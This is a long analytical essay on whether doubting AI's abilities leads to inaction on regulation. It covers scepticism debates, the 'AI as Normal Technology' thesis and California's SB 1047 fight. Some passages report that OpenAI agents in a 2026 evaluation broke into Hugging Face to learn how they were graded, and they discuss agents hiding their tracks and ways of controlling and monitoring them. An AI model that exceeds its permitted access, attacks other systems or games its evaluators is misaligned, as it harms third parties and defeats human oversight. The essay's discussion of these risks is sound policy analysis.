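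One piece of sceptical writing does fit Kagan-Kans's description almost exactly. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* argues that employers use the threat of replacement by AI to push workers into accepting lower pay, and that policymakers should therefore reject the "hype-driven narrative" about AI. Rejecting the hype would be a sensible response if the threat were empty, but it would do little to help a worker whose job AI really can do. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) is less passive. It predicts that the technology will survive a crash and urges people to start demanding a better future now.

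### What a two-year delay costs

To put numbers on the claim about delay, suppose that a legislature takes 24 months to pass a law and bring it into force. If a measure of AI's ability doubles every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the time horizon, it will be about 11 times as high (2^(24/7)) when the law takes effect as it was at the start. If it doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as high (2^6).

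| Measure doubles every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2½ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 20 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 64 times | 181 times |

GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If legislators had begun work on a law then and it took two years to take effect, the best models would by that time have a horizon of about 25 hours at the slower pace and about 146 hours at the faster one. The best models reached about 40 hours by November 2026, which is more than even the faster pace predicted. Bregman says in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that abilities now double every three months, which would mean a 256-fold increase in two years. But his own numbers, from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026, imply a doubling every four or five months.

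The arithmetic assumes that growth continues at a steady rate for two years, which nobody can promise. It also uses task length as a stand-in for whatever the law is meant to control, but a model that can complete tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Some dangers appear suddenly, when a model becomes able to do a particular thing, such as break into a bank's computers, and others barely depend on ability.

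The arithmetic also depends on the law staying tied to the technology that existed when legislators began drafting it. Rules that name particular models or set a fixed limit on computing power go out of date in this way, but a duty to report accidents doesn't, and neither does a worker's right to have a person review an automated decision to fire them. The arithmetic is therefore partly an argument for broad statutes whose details an agency updates.

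The arithmetic also doesn't show who caused the delay. Laws take a long time even when everybody agrees that they are urgent, so sceptics are responsible only for the time they add. Suppose dismissive talk holds up a two-year bill by another six months. The measure will then be about 1.8 times as high as it would have been without the extra delay if it doubles every seven months, and 2.8 times as high if it doubles every four. Those increases are still large for six months, but they are much smaller than the 11-fold and 64-fold increases over the full two years.

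Waiting also has benefits, which the table leaves out. A legislature that waits learns what the technology does, and may avoid writing rules for a problem that never comes up. The writer Freddie DeBoer made a related point in reply to an earlier column by Douthat, arguing that when a very big change arrives, nobody will need to shout at people to pay attention. Douthat answered that the change might come as a flood rather than a slowly rising sea. Fast progress favours Douthat's view, because it gives a legislature less time to act on what it has learned before that knowledge is out of date.

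### "The left is winning"

Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, replied to Kagan-Kans within about a week in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than excited about AI, local campaigns that had stopped data centres, majority support for AI laws in states such as New York, Colorado and California, and public sympathy for the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023. He argued that left-wing criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy and artists had driven much of this. He suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change what the debate is about.

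Later figures support his point about data centres. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. In June, Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a poll in which 49% of people supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed one.

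This is clearly not inaction, but it is less clear that the left deserves the credit. Merchant grants that AI company heads frightened the public by talking about automating everyone's job. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that opposition to data centres does not follow party lines. They also worry that the fight over buildings distracts from the companies' growing wealth and political influence. Stopping a data centre in one county does not settle what an AI system may do or who is responsible when it goes wrong.

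Merchant is also a poor example of the people Kagan-Kans had in mind. In a Carnegie Endowment interview in July 2026, he said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and accepted that it can write code. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, he and Kelly Hayes discuss harms that don't require AI to work especially well, such as layoffs and wider surveillance. His success shows that a harsh critic can be effective, but his reply doesn't show whether people who deny AI's abilities can be equally effective.

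### Bracy's partial agreement

Bracy mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans, but for a different reason. She writes that whether the sceptics are right about AI "doesn't really matter" politically, because the technology is already changing society and the left needs a programme for it either way. Her organisation, TechEquity, is pursuing one by leading a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that presses for AI rules in California. Its work assumes that AI will have profound effects.

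She argues that the left lacks a way of talking about AI that moves people. Its advocates talk about "algorithmic bias" and corporate governance, while parents worry about their children's attention and workers about their dignity. The most compelling case for regulation she had heard came from the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Dismissing the technology makes the problem worse, because people who have conceded that AI isn't important can't explain what it means for human life. She also attributes the left's difficulties to its groups having less money than the right or the AI safety organisations.

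Bracy's version needs fewer assumptions than Kagan-Kans's. It requires only that dismissive advocates persuade fewer voters, not that any legislator believes AI is fake. In 2023, Campos described one way this happens, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). Telling people that AI is useless "destroys all credibility" with anyone who has found it useful, and that group grows as more people use AI at work. Neither Bracy nor Campos measured the effect, though an experiment could do so by showing voters different arguments for the same bill.

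### Criticism counted as denial

Several people objected that Kagan-Kans had confused criticism with dismissal. Gita Jackson, a co-owner of the website Aftermath, replied in *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that every leftist she knew was keen on high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. She said they ask whether AI improves their lives and who profits from it. A historian commenting under the Transformer essay said that humanities scholars worry mainly about what AI does to education, and compared it to giving children a calculator before they can add. But the historian also called the belief that ChatGPT gets everything wrong "just cope".

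The objection is partly right. Kagan-Kans does say that people may have good reasons to hate AI, and that hating it is different from ignoring it. But he calls the n+1 editorial a "call to non-action" when its editors were asking writers and teachers to refuse to use AI, which is a kind of action even if it isn't legislation. His sample of four magazines is also selective. Jacobin, a leading socialist magazine, had published *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) seven months earlier, and Current Affairs' *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer* had backed a safety bill that labour unions supported and Google opposed.

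Jackson's reply also supports his main observation. She insists that predicting the next token is "exactly as simple as it sounds" however many times a machine does it, and her proof is that chatbots often miscount the letter r in "strawberry". That was a poor guide to what the models could do, since Bregman's list of their achievements includes solutions to maths problems that had stumped researchers for decades.

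### The comparison with climate denial

Kagan-Kans compares the left's view of AI with the right's view of climate change twenty years ago, and Bregman builds an essay on the comparison. It works best as a criticism of one style of argument. People who doubted global warming liked to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the effect is small, because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation and the nitrogen and oxygen around it do not. People make the same mistake when they offer "it only predicts the next word", a roughly true description of how a language model works, as proof that the model cannot do much.

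Bregman adds that climate deniers and AI sceptics both kept changing their position. Climate deniers said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad. AI sceptics said that the models only imitate, then that they can't reason, then that no serious business uses them, then that it is all a bubble. The pattern is real, but his list combines claims by many different people, some of whom thought AI was a bubble all along. It is also reasonable to drop a refuted claim and keep one that is still open, and nobody yet knows whether the AI companies will earn back what they have spent.

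The strength of the evidence differs too. Computer-checked proofs and test results establish what models can already do about as firmly as thermometers establish past warming, so a person who still says that AI can't solve new problems does resemble a climate denier. But someone who doubts that mass unemployment is five years away is disputing a forecast, not a measurement. Climate projections rest on physics that scientists understand well, whereas no comparable theory predicts how long METR's curve will keep rising or how many jobs will be lost as a result. Bregman blurs this difference when he calls METR's chart scarier than the carbon dioxide graph in Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*.

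The financial incentives also differ, since oil companies gained when the public doubted global warming, while AI companies gain when the public believes their products are powerful. A sceptic who discounts an AI company's boasts is applying the caution that people learned to apply to oil companies. The comparison with climate denial fits better when the subject is AI's dangers. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes industry insiders and political groups promoting the idea that safety warnings are a paid influence campaign, and finds that several politicians and the White House have adopted it. Those insiders resemble the lobby that promoted doubt about climate change more than n+1 does.

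The comparison with climate denial fails most clearly on policy. Someone who denies climate change has no reason to support cutting emissions, which is most of climate policy, but someone who thinks chatbots are stupid can still want laws on surveillance, copyright, energy use and automated firing. Bregman uses "denial" even more broadly, applying it to the wish to halt AI development because other countries would carry on. By that standard Sanders, who by September was sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligent AI, would be a denier, although Kagan-Kans praises him for taking AI seriously.

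Climate denial also lasted for decades, whereas part of the left has revised its view of AI much faster. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, The Nation, one of the four magazines Kagan-Kans had singled out in February, published David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which called for aggressive regulation. That same week, Jacobin published a similar argument by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. Phillips (2026) concedes that the industry exaggerates and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, but asks readers to look at the evidence anyway, since many of those giving warnings are academics and officials with nothing to sell.

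## "AI as Normal Technology": sceptics who want regulation

Several of the best-known AI sceptics have published long lists of rules they want governments to adopt, which counts against the claim that doubting AI leads to inaction. The most influential programme comes from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They argue that AI is like electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy.

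The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can stay in control of, as opposed to something like a new species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics." That is fair if a sceptic is someone who thinks AI doesn't work or has stopped improving, since both expect its capabilities to keep rising. They doubt that society will change suddenly, or that we can learn much about real work from test scores.

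### Three stages, each with a speed limit

"AI as Normal Technology" divides what people call AI progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and use of them gradually spreads through society, a stage called diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has large economic effects only after all these stages.

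Narayanan and Kapoor are least sure of the limit on how fast new AI methods are invented. They point out that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and that the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. But they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: as the software gets better, the cars drive more and gather more data, which is used to improve the software again. That loop has taken more than two decades because the cars had to learn on real roads. Companies also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI products may have to learn separately in each workplace.

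Diffusion is slowest in risky fields. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Diffusion takes time in less risky fields too, because people have to reorganise their work. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electricity had still barely raised productivity, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

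A made-up example shows how Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapidly rising test scores and still expect slow change. Suppose a technology takes five years to invent, ten to develop into products and 20 to spread. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls only from 35 years to 30.5. The example is simplified, because in reality the stages overlap and feed back into each other.

It also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor did not welcome the readers who moved towards their view in August 2025 out of disappointment with GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that these readers might not have understood that view. A weak model is evidence about invention, but their argument depends on the later stages.

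The 2026 workplace surveys, which found wide adoption and little effect on profit, fit this account well. Its weakest part is the comparison with electricity, because a generator couldn't redesign a factory, whereas an AI system can write the software that turns a method into a product and may come to help firms reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that building a translation program has become almost trivial. They expect adoption to stay slow in fields where errors have serious consequences, which is plausible for hospitals and less so for software companies.

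### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms that matter most come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, through surveillance, discrimination, job losses in particular trades and growing inequality. They consider the danger of an AI turning catastrophically against its makers the most speculative, because nobody knows yet whether the risk is above zero. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done minor work reliably. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly, the owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important work.

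"AI as Normal Technology" therefore opposes "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh enforcement. If the restrictions succeeded, a few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one model would affect every product that relied on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on restricting access would also have few other defences if a model leaked.

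Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that companies can build models that refuse all harmful requests. Each step of a phishing attack, such as reading public profiles or writing a persuasive email, is innocent by itself. The model writing the email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also work against human fraudsters.

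"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience as the alternative, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. It supports rules now that would require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, make reporting accidents a duty, and legally protect whistleblowers and researchers who test models. It also calls for early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and stronger safety nets, and suggests taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. It describes many of these policies as "no regret" because they would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

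Narayanan and Kapoor also favour promoting competition and open models, which prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against using cost-benefit calculations to decide on precautions against an AI catastrophe. If a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, it is worth the money when the chance of the disaster is above 1%. But estimates of that chance are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more, so the answer depends on whose estimate the government uses. The paper favours policies that people with very different expectations can accept. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but in practice it rules out most costly precautions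 against a disputed danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor do support sector-specific rules for particular uses of AI. They think American regulators played a small but helpful part with self-driving cars by keeping the rules light while threatening to revoke companies' licences. Cruise had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo and fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But they do not want governments to license the companies that build general-purpose models, since nobody can foresee everything people will do with such a model.

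### Attackers do not wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson tested this position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI's effect on jobs had so far been slow, but he thought AI was abnormal in one respect, because it gains abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thought this could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

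Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, because a criminal can use AI straight away even though a hospital may need years to fit it into its work. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how much governments spend on helping defenders.

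Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor judge how "extraordinary" an intervention is by how far it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what other people do with their tools, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. They warn that such measures tend to grow. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information on the internet. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

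Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to have experts use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to have suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology materials. They are open to some limits on companies. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they note that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't gain much time.

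They also explain why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict AI companies with a single order, but resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at. As of May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. This suggests a route from mild scepticism to inaction that Kagan-Kans did not describe. Someone who argues for resilience instead of restrictions may help defeat the restrictions without getting any resilience.

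### What they changed after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which includes a list of their own mistakes. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking.

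They now want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. They would spend extra money on controlling agents, for example by limiting and monitoring their access, before spending more on alignment (training them to have the right aims). They agree with the AI safety community that new policies are urgent, and they single out the danger of cyberattacks, which they say agents can now carry out largely by themselves.

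They also say that much of the framework held up. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, as one would expect if AI's dangers grow gradually. That is true of these incidents, but it is reassuring only if agents do not learn to cover their tracks before they can do serious damage.

Their view of AI capabilities has also kept changing. In May their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Yet the newsletter accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to continue improving quickly. They also announced STABL,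 a new research organisation that will study whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the best agents wrote.

The result of that work matters for the whole thesis because Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research makes such a break easier to imagine, though the speedup isn't one itself.

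Some critics of the industry dislike the thesis for the opposite reason. The education writer Audrey Watters rejected the label in a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor had gone from calling AI "snake oil" in a book title to calling it normal.

### Marcus: approval before release

Gary Marcus wants the kind of control over models that Narayanan and Kapoor resist. In May 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman. He asked for a safety review before companies release a system to huge numbers of people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. He also wanted an agency that could monitor and recall released systems, and public money for research into safer kinds of AI, and he favoured an international body.

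His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) also calls for rights for people over the data that companies train on, stronger privacy law, transparency about how companies build their systems, and legal liability for the harm they cause. Marcus urges the public to pressure companies and politicians, since he does not expect either to act unprompted.

He wants approval because he considers the systems unreliable. Altman also supported licensing at the hearing, but because of how powerful future models might become. Two people who disagreed about the technology asked for similar rules, which counts against the idea that a person's view of AI's abilities decides which rules they will want.

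### Bender and Hanna: rights and refusal

Emily Bender set out her main demands before she wrote *The AI Con*. In March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training powerful models, she and her three co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied that the letter was about imaginary dangers. They asked for laws that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and to make clear when text or images are synthetic. They wanted the companies to be responsible for making their products safe.

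In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna also call for stronger privacy protection, ways for people to challenge automated decisions, and enforcement of existing laws on matters such as discrimination and workers' rights. Beyond legislation, they want unions to bargain over automation, as the Hollywood writers did, and they encourage people to refuse to use these tools and to make fun of the claims made about them.

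Most of this would be worth having whether or not language models are parrots, though the programme would do little about a capable system that does something dangerous while its owner is testing it. Disclosing training data would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, but an enforceable duty to contain them might have.

### Salvaggio: belief as a danger

The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes a different argument in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), about the meetings where people discuss rules for AI. He compares attending a conference on AGI to going to a service in somebody else's church. He thinks the people there are sincere but share a vocabulary that assumes AGI is coming, and that anyone who questions the assumption looks unhelpful. He says people at such meetings apologise for sounding sceptical.

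He thinks talk of superhuman AI in six to ten years makes today's systems sound more robust than they are, so organisations trust them with decisions they handle badly. He thinks it also distracts from how AI companies might control society by focusing attention on how AGI might. He would rather talk about the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and which led to changes in how companies build cars.

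This is a useful warning about meetings, and the story of Epic's sepsis tool supports his point about misplaced trust. His evidence about the technology is weaker. He calls the systems "hopelessly stupid" based on his own artistic experiments with their glitches, and he attributes many apparent improvements to tricks of presentation, which can't account for the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was similarly suspicious of METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. He pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report, which came out about two weeks before the company planned to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to ask for the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

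Salvaggio writes that measures established in advance help prevent "needless catastrophes", and he doesn't conclude that governments should wait. He asks only that people work out which harms are most likely before choosing the measures.

### What the programmes say about inaction

| Sceptic | Claim about AI | Rules they support | Limits on powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Capable and improving, but large effects will take decades | Transparency, accident reporting, whistleblower protection; since 2026, clearer liability for agents and company governance standards | Mostly oppose them |
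| Marcus | Powerful but unreliable; larger language models alone won't reach AGI | Safety review before release, an agency with recall powers, liability, data rights | Supports them |
| Bender and Hanna | Imitation without understanding, sold with a misleading name | Disclosure of training data, labels on synthetic media, privacy and labour protection | Consider the feared superintelligence a fantasy |
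| Salvaggio | Brittle, and people overrate it | Safety checks that include social effects; early measures against likely harms | Thinks rules for AGI rest on speculation |

Everyone in the table wants governments to do something, so the inaction argument is wrong as a general claim about sceptics. Harsher critics of the technology don't necessarily want weaker rules, either. Marcus criticises language models much more harshly than Narayanan does, and wants much tighter control of them.

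The narrower claim, that doubt changes which rules people ask for, holds up better. These programmes tend to leave out rules against dangers that nobody has seen yet. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best example because they have been candid about it. In 2025 they wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, and they said little about duties for companies that are still testing a model. The incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the gap within weeks, but laws take years, and a legislature that had followed their 2025 essay would have started late.

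Marcus is a partial exception. The agency he proposed would catch some unforeseen dangers, since a reviewer checking for unreliability may find other problems. He had also argued that even a small chance of being wrong about AI's limits was reason to prepare. A sceptic who accepts that they might be wrong can support precautions that would be unnecessary if their forecast were right.

### The case for preparing early

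*Radical Optionality*, a paper also hosted by the legal research institute LawAI, gives the fullest reply to people who would leave such dangers until later. It starts from the premise that there is a real possibility AI will bring changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. It acknowledges that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would work best. But it argues that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such military importance, and that building the institutions to do so will take years, so waiting until the capabilities exist would be too late.

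People can accept this argument without believing that superintelligence is near, but it assumes that the institutions take a long time to build and would still be useful if the forecast were wrong. Government experts who can test a model would be useful either way, but an agency with broad powers to license models might not be. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that it would use those powers even if the danger never arrived.

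A blunter critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suspects that the 2025 essay is popular because people want it to be true. In the original version, the critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but calls this the wrong question. The reason given is a less precise forecast than theirs, that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

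The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Both want more expertise in government, and Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. To be ready to stop an unsafe training run next year, a government would need legal authority to order it, staff who could assess the run, and access to the company's records. Congress could provide all three now and leave the power to halt training unused until specified conditions were met. That would meet much of the demand for early preparation, and Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to object to than licensing every model, which they oppose.

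## What opponents of AI laws argued: California's safety bills and the attempt to bar state laws

Two fights over American legislation show which arguments people use to oppose AI laws. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic dangers from AI in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. In Washington, Republicans began trying in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. If the claim that AI is all hype discourages regulation, opponents should have argued that AI was too weak to need rules. Some opponents in California said something close to that, but they also said that AI was too valuable to slow down. In Washington, opponents of state laws relied almost entirely on the second argument.

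### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered anyone who took such a model and spent more than $10 million training it further.

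The bill addressed "critical harm", which it defined narrowly as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

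Before training a covered model, developers would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan with tests for critical harm. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

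One type of reportable incident was a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Many people thought this unlikely in 2024. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though the damage was far below $500 million.

### "Entirely theoretical"

Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose-area Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

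Lofgren's footnote on that point cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The citation is an example of sceptical ideas reaching a legislator who then opposed a law, which Kagan-Kans did not have. But Kapoor and colleagues had concluded that existing research was insufficient to say how much open models add to the dangers people already face. Lofgren treated the lack of good research as a sign that there was little danger. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models.

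Eight groups, including the technology trade association NetChoice, went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used such a model to cause a mass-casualty event. Citing a news item on the website ScienceDaily, they also quoted a conclusion that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat.

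This is the closest either fight came to the inaction argument, because lobbyists cited a claim about what AI cannot do as a reason to veto a safety law. Even if the claim was true, it was a bad reason, because one of the main risks the bill addressed was a person using a model to help build a weapon, and a model does not have to learn anything new by itself to help with that.

On 6 September a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that he would be regulating "a technology that does not yet exist" for threats that did not seem imminent. It also warned that the bill could devastate the AI economy. These complaints don't fit together well, because a law that bound only a non-existent technology would cost companies little until the technology arrived. The coalition could answer that investors look ahead, and that the bill would affect smaller companies that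 build on large models. But the economic damage was also a forecast, and NetChoice and its allies called it "all too real" in the same letter in which they dismissed the dangers as theoretical.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, signed the joint letter. In the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024), policy director Todd O'Boyle said that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* than with the real world.

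Claims that AI progress was slowing came up less often. The clearest example is a later essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Its author wrote that "Progress is slowing, not accelerating", and that the greater risk might be regulating AI as if science fiction were fact. The essay compares AI with railways and antibiotics, where big discoveries became rarer as the field matured, and treats Newsom's veto as a hopeful sign. It uses a forecast of slowing progress to argue against rules, as Kagan-Kans would expect. METR's measurements have since shown progress speeding up.

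### "The worst time"

The companies and investors with the most money at stake did not call AI weak. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with American ones. It wrote that AI's importance to the economy and national security made this "the worst time" for new burdens. It also argued that the bill would add almost nothing because the law already bans making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks.

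Andreessen Horowitz expected AI to grow so fast that the bill's thresholds would soon catch start-ups. It said that the computing power used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and pointed out that export controls in the 1990s covered "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and expected the number to triple within a year. But that threshold applied to further training of a model the bill already covered, while a new model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations. At 4.1-fold a year, training runs would grow from the lower figure to the higher one in about ten months, so the forecast was only a little early. The $100 million condition would still have exempted most small companies.

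OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in similar terms. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that "the AI revolution is only just beginning" and wanted federal rules instead of state ones so that America could keep its advantage over countries like China. He supported the bill's aim of safe development and thought weapons risks were serious enough to need national security agencies' expertise. Meta objected mainly to the drafting. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the company's complaints that the bill required compliance with standards that did not exist and put unrealistic obligations on developers of open-source models.

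Some of the opposition was misleading. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely rebuts a letter from start-up founders that said developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their software. He also traces how critics cited each other. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, relied on earlier criticism from members of Congress and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. Officials who received many letters were therefore getting fewer independent judgements than it seemed.

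### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost would miss small specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would also hold large models to strict standards even for harmless work, because it didn't consider whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and opened the message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

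He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He wrote that AI's capabilities were growing at an impressive pace and that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he asked that any rules rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about where their abilities were heading.

Some of these objections conflict. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, which would increase the burden on the industry Newsom wanted to protect. Redrafting could have fixed the thresholds, since the bill already let a state agency change the computing limit from 2027. The request for evidence was harder to satisfy and became the centre of the later argument.

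In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attributes the veto to a backlash. She argues that campaigners frightened people with talk of extinction, used the fear to demand harsh rules, and then lost public support. Her description fits some campaigners. The Center for AI Safety, which backed SB 1047, had earlier proposed banning open models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a limit that would have covered Meta's Llama 2. But Newsom's veto message is poor evidence that fear had discredited regulation, because it did not mention exaggerated warnings and agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a disaster.

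### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which experts from about 30 countries helped write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. The dilemma is that AI may improve too quickly for governments to collect solid evidence before they must decide. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave them no time to prepare.

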